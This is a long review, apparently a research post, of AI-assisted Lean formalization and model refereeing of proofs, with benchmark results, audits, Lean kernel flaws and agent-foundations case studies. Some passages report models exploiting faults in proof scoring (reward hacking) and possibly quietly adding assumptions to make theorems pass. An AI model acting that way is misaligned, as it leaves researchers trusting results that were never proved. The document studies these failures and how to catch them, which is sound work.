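In Patel, Arias and colleagues' *MathAtlas* (2026), models translated material from 103 graduate textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and matched the text. The best system for definitions got 16.7% right, and the best for statements (which include theorems, examples and exercises) got 9.8%. Scores may be lower for statements because many depend on several definitions, and a mistake in any of these makes the statement wrong. On about 700 items that depended on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best model got 2.6% right.

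Most of the failures did not compile, so nobody could mistake them for successes. But of the 28.5% of the best system's definitions that did compile, about four in ten did not match the textbook. The four-in-ten figure is rough because another model judged the matches, and in a separate test that model agreed with human labels on only 80% of definitions.

Definitions already in Mathlib came out right 27.9% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the others. (Patel and colleagues give two overall rates for definitions, 16.7% and 20.3%, and this comparison is consistent with the second.) On TaoBench, too, provers did worse with definitions that differed from Mathlib's.

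The systems in MathAtlas were open models, now well behind the best. In *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could write definitions that later work could use. The test covers eight theories, such as Markov chains and error-correcting codes, with 9 to 20 definitions each. After a model had written a theory's definitions, GPT-5.6 Sol used them to state increasingly advanced results. The whole set of definitions failed if even one result forced GPT-5.6 Sol to revise a definition, work around it or misstate the result.

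| Model writing the definitions | Usable sets, from the textbook's wording | Usable sets, from clarified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 44% |

Each percentage is based on only 16 sets, but the benefit of clearer wording is large for every model. To clarify the definitions, Pan and colleagues wrote out edge cases and conventions that the textbooks leave unstated. They also read the later results to see what the definitions had to cover. Someone inventing a new formalism can write out the edge cases and conventions, but may not yet know the later results.

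Lean helps a model much more with a bad proof than with a bad theorem statement. During the construction of *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs.

People also make these mistakes. Human experts had written and reviewed the 50 *Annals* statements before the AI audit found errors in 11 of them. According to the same paper, FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of misformalizations by October 2026. Some statements may have needed more than one correction, so these figures don't give an error rate.

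### Auditing formal statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems. The checks covered about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 findings, but these totals count different versions of a collection separately, so the same problem may appear more than once. Most of the findings are warnings. For example, the checks flag a division if they cannot prove that the divisor is nonzero, because Lean defines 2/0 as 0. They also flag subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Many such expressions are harmless in context.

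Only 398 findings came with a formal certificate that something was wrong. Half of these were the same type of defect in one collection, ProverBench, whose files declared statements as axioms, so a solver could cite them without proof. The totals therefore show that defects are common enough to matter, but they don't measure what share of formal statements are wrong.

The defects can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable. Two AI provers solved none of them, but after corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Formal versions that are too weak raise scores instead, because they are easier than the original problems.

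Automatic checks can't decide whether a statement matches its source, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also gave this task to models. They used 92 problems with known labels and asked about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 missed 9% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were wrong. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that it flagged about 52% of the cases where there was no error.

Newer models do better, at least on a different test. LeanReviewBench contains 197 pairs of a mathematical claim and Lean code from real projects, and 110 of the pairs don't match. The model also sees the project's definitions. With a short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 19% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged about 14% of the faithful versions. A more structured prompt reduced missed mismatches to 7% but increased false alarms to about 46%. If 30 of 100 formal statements were wrong, about 71% of the model's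 flags would be correct with the short prompt and 46% with the structured one.

GPT-6 Astra proposed the labels behind these rates, and a person decided only the cases where it was unsure. If the two OpenAI models make the same mistake, the test may count it as a correct answer.

GPT-6.1 Sol also gave some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. With the structured prompt, it identified 101 mismatches, but GPT-6 Astra judged that only 92 of the explanations agreed with the reference. In one case, the source required a finite integral domain, a number system with subtraction, while the Lean version allowed systems without subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol dismissed this difference by wrongly claiming that the Lean conditions guaranteed a field, in which one can both subtract and divide. The numbers 0 and 1, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, meet those conditions but don't form a field,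 because adding anything to 1 gives 1, so no element cancels it. The model apparently applied a fact about a familiar structure to one with a weaker definition.

Models miss some errors because they excuse a difference they have already noticed. *Fyan* (2026) uses a model to compare texts with Lean statements and lets it accept certain routine conversions. In a test of 300 statements, the model missed 46 inconsistencies and had recorded every one as an acceptable conversion. Naik and colleagues saw models excuse missing arguments in ordinary proofs in much the same way.

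But people can disagree about which differences matter. *Fyan* rechecked the test's 300 original labels under one strict criterion and changed 56 of them.

### From the paper to the code

A formalization project may contain thousands of verified lemmas and still lack the main theorem of the paper it formalizes. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that searches the code for each result in the paper.

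1. LeanTrail extracts the definitions, lemmas and theorems from the paper, and all the declarations from the Lean project.
2. For each item in the paper, a text search picks the 20 likeliest counterparts in Lean.
3. A model compares the statements and labels each candidate as equivalent, partial or unrelated. It doesn't see the proofs.
4. A separate program traces everything a Lean proof depends on and looks for "sorry" placeholders.
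5. Fixed rules combine the results. They might classify a theorem as fully formalized, as stated but not proved, as partly matched, or as missing.

The model can't affect step 4, so it can't make an unproved theorem count as proved, but it may misjudge what a theorem means.

On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail chose the right category about 92% of the time with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Sol. Half the items were missing from the code, which makes that figure easier to reach. The two models made different mistakes on the rest. Gemini missed errors, since 17.9% of the items it reported as fully formalized were not. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistake, but it recognized only about half of the items that were fully formalized. Repeated runs agreed on at least 96 of the 98 items, so running the same model again would hardly help.

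One mismatch in their data involves the order of quantifiers. A paper on arithmetic progressions requires a single constant that works in every case, but the Lean version lets the constant depend on the case. The order matters in the same way for lower expectations. Each payoff has a coin that gives its worst case, but no single coin does this for every payoff, which is why the split of E_C[f+g] fails.

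In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) grade each claim twice on a scale from 0, for an ordinary written proof, to 4, for a result that fits a shared library and has passed human review. The technical grade measures how complete the Lean proof is. The credited grade also depends on whether the statement matches its source. Suppose a theorem should hold for all nonnegative numbers a and b, but someone formalizes it only for numbers of at least 1. A complete proof of this narrower statement earns a technical grade of 3 and a credited grade of 0.

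Mickus and Petkevičius applied this scale to a project on multiplying integers in fewer than n log n steps. The project runs on *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform where people check the main statements and AI agents fill in the proofs. The platform listed five of the project's ten parts as proved, but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered only particular fixed numbers. In a separate session, the kernel accepted 21 theorems from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but none advanced the theorem it was supposed to prove.

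Mickus and Petkevičius don't audit the lemmas inside a complete proof, because an odd or trivial one does no harm there. But the final statement alone can depend on many definitions. In LeanReviewBench, the median case involved 10 project declarations, but two cases involved more than 4,700 each. On Prove2Me, an agent translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics so auditors don't have to read code. However, an agent that guesses the intended theorem might add a condition that is missing from the Lean statement.

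### A valid theorem with a different proof

A complete Lean proof of a faithfully formalized theorem does not show that the paper's own proof is right. In the earlier example, the paper gives a faulty proof of a true theorem: if E_C[f] ≥ 0 and E_C[g] ≥ 0, then E_C[f+g] ≥ 0. A model formalizing it could replace the author's split with the valid inequality for sums. Lean would then accept the theorem, and the author would never learn about the mistake.

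Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, address this problem with a system called Pistis. It divides a written proof into single assertions and gives each one a matching step in Lean. The system requires five things:

- The pieces together cover the whole written proof.
- Each piece makes one assertion.
- The formal version of each assertion, and of its assumptions, is faithful.
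- The formal steps follow the original order.
- Each cited result appears before the step that uses it.

Scripts check the first, fourth and fifth requirements, and human experts check the other two. If Pistis can't prove a step, it looks for a counterexample or tries to prove the opposite.

Mao and colleagues applied Pistis to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* and found at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the English translation. For one theorem about triangles with two equal angles, a short Lean proof by symmetry would have been valid but would not have tested Euclid's argument by contradiction.

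This can show a referee where a proof fails, which an ordinary formalization may not. In the example above, it would stop at the faulty split. But Euclidean geometry has a fixed set of axioms and well-developed software for filling in small steps. In a new formalism, someone would have to build these tools first, and the experts who compare each sentence with its formal version would have to understand the new definitions.

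### The LeBrun–Salamon audit

A formalization in a specialized area may need hundreds of definitions that Mathlib lacks. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 to formalize the central part of their proof in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*. The conjecture says that every curved space of a certain kind belongs to a known list. Their formalization is about 240,000 lines of Lean and takes results from earlier papers as explicit hypotheses.

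They worried most that the main theorem might be vacuous. It could hold without establishing anything if no space satisfied their definitions, or if one of the borrowed results were false as written in Lean.

When the code still relied on 48 borrowed results, a GPT-6 Astra agent spent several hours attacking it. The agent could succeed by refuting a borrowed result or by proving the conjecture in a higher dimension, where a proof was thought to be out of reach. The second goal makes sense because a faulty assumption often makes too much provable, as the wrong definition of lower expectation did.

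The agent did not prove the stronger theorem, but it found errors in two of the 48 borrowed results. In one, the Lean version did not match the source. In the other, the Lean version matched the source, but the published statement was wrong, so a referee who only compared the two would have missed the error. Daura Serrano and colleagues fixed both, then proved many of the remaining results in Lean, leaving 16 or 17 as hypotheses, depending on the dimension.

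The attack targeted the borrowed results more directly than the 500 definitions. Daura Serrano and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review a sample of 50 definitions, and it classed seven as needing deep review. They estimate that 40 to 50 of the 500 would take significant work to verify, although scaling up the sample gives about 70. They have not yet constructed a space in Lean that satisfies their definitions. Doing so would rule out the first kind of vacuity, and they consider it more important than removing further hypotheses.

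### Software specifications

In software, the specification corresponds to the definition. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as an implementation (the code that runs), a specification (a formal contract for what the code must do), and a proof that the code fulfills the contract.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification is incomplete because it does not require the output to contain the same items as the input. One can detect this by checking whether the specification accepts an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2. A specification can also be too strict. If it requires every item to be larger than the one before, it rejects the correct output for the list 2, 2.

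Most benchmarks for verified code provide the specification, so they don't test whether a model can write one. The comparisons in *P³* (2026) and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) list only two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, that require the model to write the specification, the code and the proof. Both compare the model's specification with a reference specification in Lean. If the two can be proved equivalent in Lean, the model's specification omits nothing that the reference includes.

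But the reference specification may be wrong too. CLEVER has 161 problems adapted from programming exercises. *WybeCoder* (2026) translated CLEVER's specifications into another notation, had people review them, and corrected several errors in the originals. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* audited CLEVER with AI agents and also found errors that expose a weakness in the benchmark's scoring. When a reference is incomplete, a complete specification fails the comparison and an equally incomplete one passes.

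A failed comparison is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), which evaluated model-written specifications on both benchmarks in September 2026, warns that failing to find a proof of equivalence does not show that two specifications differ. Similar wording is not a reliable sign of equivalence either. For a VERINA problem on integer square roots, the model's specification was equivalent to the reference although the two looked only moderately alike, so a judge who relied on appearance might have wrongly reported a mismatch.

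Verifying existing software requires another translation, from the program's language into Lean. According to *AutoSpec* (2026), a language model that translates the code may change its meaning, and the proof would then be about a different program. *AutoSpec* instead uses a mechanical translator for Rust code.

A bug hunt in a program verified in Lean found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification ruled out. The other was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. Neither showed a mistake in the proofs, but a user who heard only that the program was "verified" might have expected protection from both.

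### When the kernel is wrong

Every problem so far has been about what a formal statement means, but the kernel can also be faulty. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar found a flaw in Lean's kernel that let it accept a proof of any statement, and he used the flaw to produce a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.

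Lean's developers released a fix on July 28. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the flaw could also be exploited against Comparator, a tool that checks whether a submitted proof establishes a trusted statement. A separately written checker did not share the flaw, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the flaw and an unrelated bug in that checker. That bug has also been fixed. Both Claude and people who read the supposed disproof could see that it was a cheat.

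In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported fixes for three more flaws that could have let the kernel accept false results. AI-driven attacks on the kernel had found the flaws, and the developers added further defensive checks.

That month, two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed proof could survive expert review. The one betting yes wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but turns out to be flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined the proof, and finding the flaw must have taken at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement of the theorem.

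This bettor, who has worked in formal methods and computer security, argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs because software can score them. Such training has repeatedly produced models that exploit faults in the scoring. As models improve, some of their tricks should also get past people who review the code.

The other bettor, who writes and reviews software for inspecting and extending Lean, agrees that more bugs exist and that models will exploit them, but expects experts to notice. An exploit usually needs unusual code, which can be hidden in only a limited number of places. It also has to look normal under many kinds of inspection. For instance, the false Collatz proof caused errors when someone tried to write one of its definitions as ordinary Lean code. Reviewers can export a suspicious proof as plain data and examine it without running any of the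 attacker's code.

These defenses work well against exploits of Lean itself. They help less with a misstated theorem, which the second bettor admits to having said little about. A wrong definition can consist entirely of ordinary code, like the version of lower expectation in which every value is 0. To catch it, the Lean programmers would also have to know what the author meant.

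## Agent foundations: what researchers have seen when they delegate

In agent foundations, it may be hard to find even one reviewer besides the author who knows what the definitions are supposed to mean. A few researchers in the field have described what happened when they gave mathematical work to language models. They write mostly about using models to produce proofs rather than referee them, and none counts missed errors or false alarms. Two explain how they checked the work, and one reports what the checks caught.

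### "Google Search Plus Plus"

In March 2026, someone asked in the LessWrong thread *AI for Agent Foundations etc.* whether anyone was using current AI for agent foundations or other theoretical safety work. A researcher who works with David Lorell answered that Lorell tries to hand something to a model at least once a day. The researcher said models did best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. Occasionally one combined a few such facts to complete a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. For anything novel, the researcher called them "almost always useless", because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense.

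Lorell and his colleague can dismiss such an answer because they know what the words should mean, but someone with only a rough grasp of the theory might mistake it for an expert objection.

The March verdict is about models that are now well out of date. Later in the thread, someone asked whether Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol were any different. One commenter had noticed no significant difference on novel work, but admitted to having become lazy about testing it. Another was still testing both and thought it was too early to say, but found them clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well. Someone apparently on Lorell's team replied that Claude Code had dramatically sped up their programming, even before Fable. They said it could quickly write simple experiments, but its taste was mediocre, and for everything other than code it was still mostly a better search engine.

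### Trust between logical inductors

The LessWrong post *What comes with cheap math?* is more hopeful and more detailed. It describes two months of what its author calls "vibe research", during which the author and a collaborator, Anson Berns, were studying trust between logical inductors. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It keeps revising the probabilities so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against them while risking only a limited loss.

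The project models both human intellectual progress and AI systems that improve over time as logical inductors, in order to study when the human can justifiably trust the AI. Its criterion for trust comes from *Deference Done Better*, and the two researchers have been translating that paper's results into the language of logical induction. Berns has concentrated on negative results and the post's author on positive ones.

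Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work, and GPT-5.5 gave some second opinions. The author asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, but had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. Instead, the author asked the AI how each Lean proof worked and whether it proved the claim made in the prose, and tried to understand the mathematical argument as one would when reading a paper. Several times, this revealed big gaps between the claim and what Lean had verified. The author expects there are more.

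These gaps are misformalizations, which Lean could not have reported. Simple questioning found several, which is encouraging. But the author was asking a model about translations it had mostly produced itself, and in LeanReviewBench even GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, missed between 7% and 19% of the mismatches, depending on the prompt. At those rates, checking a project with 20 mismatches would leave one to four undetected. The post does not give the number of gaps or how serious each one was, so it is hard to tell how far the remaining results can be trusted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that Lean code carries an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs some tests first.

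The author felt that Claude Opus 4.8 had passed a tipping point, after which one could "just keep going and keep making progress", but could not confidently say that AI had sped up the work. Understanding the results afterwards took weeks, and the author expected to need at least two more weeks to write a rough draft by hand. The author calls this backlog "intellectual debt", by analogy with technical debt, the repairs that programmers have to make later when they write code too quickly.

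This account conflicts less with the March verdict than it seems. Claude Opus 4.8 is probably newer than the models Lorell was using then, so some of the difference may be real improvement. The tasks also differed. Translating known results about trust into a known theory of logical uncertainty comes close to combining existing facts, which models could already do occasionally in March. Lorell's colleague was complaining about work for which the right concepts did not exist yet.

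### Games against one's future self

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, posted on LessWrong in October 2026, came out of an extension of the MATS research program, with Richard Ngo as mentor. According to the disclosure at the end, the author used Claude Opus 5.5 extensively to find and understand existing work and to draft some of the mathematics, then substantially reviewed and rewrote all of the drafted mathematics. The disclosure lists no errors, which could mean that the drafts had none or that the author fixed them without recording them.

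The post treats a person at different times as a series of separate decision-makers, called time-slices. It is a good example of a proof that a model might misjudge, because it weakens a textbook definition just enough to break a textbook shortcut. Suppose one person chooses A or B today and again tomorrow, with these payoffs:

| Today | Tomorrow | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 |
| A | B | 0 |
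| B | A | 0 |
| B | B | 1 |

The plan "choose B today, and choose B tomorrow whatever happened today" has a payoff of 1. Changing only today's choice or only tomorrow's lowers the payoff to 0, so neither time-slice can do better alone. But changing both choices would raise it to 2.

The textbook shortcut is the one-shot deviation principle. If no change to a single choice would help in any situation, including situations the plan never reaches, then no combination of changes would help either. The plan above does not meet that condition, because if the person chose A today, the plan would have them choose B tomorrow and get 0, when A would give them 2. The post also defines a weaker kind of equilibrium, which only requires that no single change would help in situations the plan reaches. The plan meets this weaker requirement because it never reaches the situation after A.

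Under the weaker definition, "no single change helps" does not imply "no change helps". A model referee might still accept the inference because the textbook principle allows it, which would be the same kind of missed error as splitting a lower expectation. The post states the difference clearly, and its author knows the textbook result well enough to prove it. Someone who let the model write both the definition and the proof would be relying on the model to detect that the textbook principle no longer applies.

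The post also omits the proof of one lemma, which splits a plan's value into the parts before and after a given time, because it is "morally obvious". A strict referee would probably object, but the author could answer by writing out the calculation, so the objection would be to a gap and not a false statement. Because posts like this one are less formal than journal papers, a model with a strict prompt is likely to raise many such objections.

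### The case for delegating

Agent foundations is in some ways a good field for using a model as a referee. The definitions in a paper often fit on a page or two, so the author can put all of them in the prompt. The best models did very well on short proofs in NDL, a language that the prompt defined in a few pages. A reader who knows some game theory can likewise learn the new equilibria in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* from a few definitions and examples.

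Small counterexamples also settle many disputed steps. The payoff table above refutes an inference about games of any length, and the coin example refutes one about lower expectations. Anyone can check either in a minute. A researcher who asks for a counterexample therefore has a good chance of getting one that is easy to judge.

Finite counterexamples are less useful for logical inductors because many of the important claims about inductors concern the long run. One such claim is that the probability an inductor assigns to a provable statement approaches 1. An inductor that still gives the statement a probability of 10% after a million days is not a counterexample, because the probability may rise later. To refute such a claim, the model would have to describe an infinite process and prove how it behaves, and that proof would also need a referee. Finite counterexamples are therefore a strong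 reason to delegate work on small games and finite sets of distributions, but only a weak one for idealized learners.

Models can also help by recognizing known mathematics under a new name. Researchers in agent foundations borrow from economics, logic and probability, and may reinvent something that specialists have already studied. Lorell's colleague found models best at this task, and *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* used Opus 5.5 for the same purpose. The post notes that other people had thought of its equilibria before but had not found them very interesting. If a known theorem covers a new lemma, the author can read the reference instead of trusting the model's reasoning, but still has to check that the theorem uses the same definition.

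### The case against

Models have had less practice with these definitions than with standard ones, but how much this matters when the definitions are in the prompt is an open question. TaoBench gives a reason for concern, since provers did far worse on exercises that needed ten or more of Tao's own definitions. Stating a result about trust between logical inductors requires definitions of markets, traders, efficient computation and trust. Mathlib includes standard mathematics such as real numbers and limits, but researchers have to find or write Lean versions of the rest. Each new definition could be misformalized, and the gaps found in the trust project are consistent with this concern.

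A project can still build such a foundation. For example, a second group working on open-source game theory could reuse the ten existing Lean definitions and would only have to review what it added. The trust project has shared a folder of its chats, summaries and meeting recordings so that others can join in. This helps with review, but the project's author warns readers to expect some "AI slop" in the folder.

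The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. Outside readers of a new theory of agency can check the algebra, but often cannot tell whether a definition omits a case the author cares about. In each account above, someone who already knew the subject judged the model's work. The accounts are therefore evidence about experts who use a model as an assistant, but much weaker evidence about people who let a model referee a theory because no expert is available.

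Definitions also change, so an argument that was valid under last month's version of a concept may fail under the current one. A model that reads old and new posts together may mix up the versions, which could easily happen with the old and new notation of infra-Bayesianism. Formalizing a theory too early can waste work, since changing a basic definition may break hundreds of proofs.

Lean partly makes up for this by reporting exactly which proofs no longer work after a change. Repairing them is tedious work with an objective test of success, so a model can reasonably do it. The danger is that the model may repair a theorem by quietly adding an assumption. *What comes with cheap math?* gives this as an example of how easily one can fudge a formal result.

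Some people in agent foundations object to relying on certified proofs for a different reason. They prove theorems mainly to understand agency better, so a correct proof that nobody understands is of little use to them. This objection is weaker when the model acts as a referee, because the researcher has already written the argument and wants to know where it fails. But if the model also writes the repair, the researcher still has to understand that repair before building on it.

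### Is it the right definition?

A referee can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions and still not know whether the definitions describe what the author wanted to study. Here is a simplified criterion of trust (not the one in *What comes with cheap math?*) that shows how far apart these questions can be. An AI adviser rates each of many plans with a probability of success. Call the adviser trustworthy if it meets two conditions for every number t:

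- Of the plans it rates at t or higher, a share of at least t succeed.
- Of the plans it rates at t or lower, a share of at most t succeed.

A condition holds automatically if there are no plans with such a rating. Suppose half of all plans succeed, and compare four advisers.

| Adviser's ratings | High ratings justified? | Low ratings justified? | Helps to choose a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every plan | Yes | No | No |
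| 50% for every plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70% for half the plans, of which 80% succeed; 30% for the rest, of which 20% succeed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90% for half the plans, of which 80% succeed; 10% for the rest, of which 20% succeed | No | No | Yes |

The criterion accepts the adviser that gives every plan the same rating, although its advice is useless. It rejects the overconfident adviser in the last row, even though following its high ratings would raise anyone's success rate from 50% to 80%. Every entry in the table is easy to verify, and a model could prove general theorems about the criterion in Lean. But such checks don't settle whether "trustworthy" is a good name for the criterion, which depends on whether the researcher cares about honest probabilities or good decisions.

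Assumptions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a theorem assumes that exactly 70% of the plans rated 70% succeed, and likewise for every other rating. Both conditions then follow almost immediately. The theorem is correct, but it assumes nearly everything a person worried about AI would want to know.

*What comes with cheap math?* separates three things that a person still has to judge: whether the Lean code matches the written explanation, whether the explanation matches the intuition behind it, and whether the intuition matches reality. Models have at least been tested on comparisons like the first. The post also lists known weaknesses of its own approach, all of which concern the last two comparisons and would remain even if the proof were flawless. For example, its agents "two-box" in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it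 expects you to leave a second box with a small sum untouched. Agents who take both boxes usually miss the million. The setup also ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast of a bank run that causes one.

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* leaves open what coherence means in games. Its author expected that players who coordinate better with their future selves would have fewer equilibria, because they could escape plans like "B today, B tomorrow". But subgame perfect equilibrium, which allows the fewest equilibria of the standard definitions, describes players who cannot rely on their future selves to carry out a threat that would leave them worse off. The author admits to being confused about coherence and offers a tentative definition. A referee could check whether a theorem follows from that definition, but it would be a mistake to treat the definition as settled.

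### Can models judge what is worth pursuing?

The nearest measurements of this kind of judgment come from tests of research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments, then asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time on judgments they felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree about which proposal in these pairs was better 77% of the time.

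Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' favorite in 60% of pairs. Random guessing would score at least that well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so even this result is only weak evidence of skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models.

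Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If these 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such cases models pay too much attention to how closely a proposal answers the question. Similarly, a model comparing definitions might prefer the one that best fits the author's wording, even if another would be more useful. A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is reasonable, and a model that could read the literature and work through examples might do better.

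*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested six models, which read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers from 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst. This is discouraging for a field that needs new concepts, although experts may underrate unfamiliar ideas.

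Neither test includes questions about mathematical definitions, and *TASTE* covers only empirical research, so both are indirect evidence about agent foundations. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of the kind of argument found in philosophy, where no experiment can quickly show who is right. Choosing a definition of trust or coherence is more like making such an argument than picking an experiment.

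The difference in feedback also affects which work is safe to delegate. Researchers at Anthropic who built automated alignment researchers chose problems where a benchmark decides whether a fix works. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous where flawed human judgment can let mistakes through. Agent foundations contains both kinds of work. If a model proposes that a lemma about the four advisers fails, someone can check by counting the successful plans. But if it proposes a better definition of a trustworthy adviser, the researcher has to decide what "trustworthy" was supposed to mean, and the model's confidence doesn't help with that decision.

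## How to check a delegated referee

A small research group can test how well a model referees proofs in the group's own formalism, even though no published test covers it. Most of the work falls to the few people who understand the definitions, so it matters what each check can establish.

### Seeded errors

One person takes proofs that the group has already checked, plants one error in some copies and leaves the others valid. For each planted error, this person records in an answer key the step that fails, the reason and, if possible, a counterexample. The model referees every proof in a fresh conversation, with the full definitions and the prompt the group uses for real work. A second person, who doesn't know which proofs contain errors, notes any step marked as wrong in each report and the reason given before opening the answer key.

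A seeded error counts as found only if the report identifies the right step and gives the right reason. Arkoudas and Batzoglou separately counted correct rejections that gave the wrong location, and a group should do the same. The group also needs to include the valid proofs in its test. In one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests, DeepSeek-V3 rejected every valid proof, and such a model would get a perfect score for its verdicts on a test with only flawed proofs.

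Suppose the model finds all 60 seeded errors. If its true miss rate for such errors were 5%, it would find all 60 only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The group can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 5%. The table gives this upper limit for other results.

| Seeded errors | Upper limit if the model finds all | Upper limit if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
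| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests claims from research papers, no method raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls. That is encouraging, but a method with a 14% false-alarm rate would still raise none on 19 controls about one time in eighteen.

Planting 60 errors takes 15 hours at a quarter of an hour each. A group with few proofs can plant different errors in copies of the same one. But 60 proofs that all split E_C[f+g] into E_C[f] + E_C[g] would repeat one test 60 times, and the limit holds only for errors like those planted. The set should include steps that are valid only under the familiar definition and steps that are valid only under the new one. It should also include subtle errors, since even the strongest systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found only 57%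 to 73% of the subtle errors planted in scientific papers.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions in machine learning papers and tested a reviewing system built on Claude Sonnet 4. Across four reviews, the system caught over 70% of the contradictions of a paper's main claims at least once. On withdrawn papers, it found only 16% to 26% of the errors that the authors had admitted, depending on how closely a report had to match. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, so the change of field may explain part of the gap. But human raters found that about a third of a sample of planted contradictions did not fit well with the surrounding sentences. A group can make its test more realistic by adding mistakes saved from its own drafts.

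Proofs labeled valid can also contain errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, rechecked the solutions in Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 labeled valid were flawed. One contained the false claim that a certain way of dividing a rectangle always produces parallel strips. A rectangle with one piece on top and two side by side below is a counterexample. Someone should therefore check each apparent false alarm before counting it as one.

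A model can help with the scoring if it has the answer key. In an early experiment on the blog Lemmata, o3-mini gave a correct critique an average of 3.75 out of 4 and an incorrect critique 1 out of 4. Barkallah and colleagues have the judge first summarize the known error in one sentence, then decide whether the report identifies the same error. But the judge Teo and colleagues used recognized only 87% of correct detections in a trial, so for 60 errors it is safer for a person to do the scoring.

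### Objections that someone can check

The group can require evidence with every objection. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this evidence a witness and require that a person can check it from a short excerpt. A witness might be a counterexample to a false step, or two readings of an ambiguous question that lead to different answers. For a gap, it is the exact claim that lacks an argument.

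For the faulty theorem about lower expectations, a usable report would contain four things:

- **Step:** E_C[f+g] = E_C[f] + E_C[g], copied from the source file.
- **Definition it violates:** E_C[f] is the smallest expectation of f under any distribution in C.
- **Counterexample:** f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), where C contains every possible coin.
- **Calculation:** the left side is 1 and the right side is 0 + 0.

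If the paper doesn't specify whether C includes the coins that always land the same way, the model can report the ambiguity and give both versions of C as evidence.

A person or a short program should redo the calculation. In *From Prose to Properties*, model judges sometimes marked a property as holding even though the evidence included a counterexample. They also made 26 arithmetic errors in which the number had the right size but the wrong sign.

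Some gaps have no counterexample, so the group can also accept an objection if the referee identifies the exact step and the relevant definition or missing argument. The group can keep vaguer complaints in a separate list and read them last.

Marro and colleagues let a panel of models settle a dispute when the panel is unanimous, and ask people only when it splits. That saves time on familiar mathematics. But when a proof redefines a term, every model might mistakenly use the term's familiar meaning, so a person should check unanimous decisions too.

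### A second model to judge the objections

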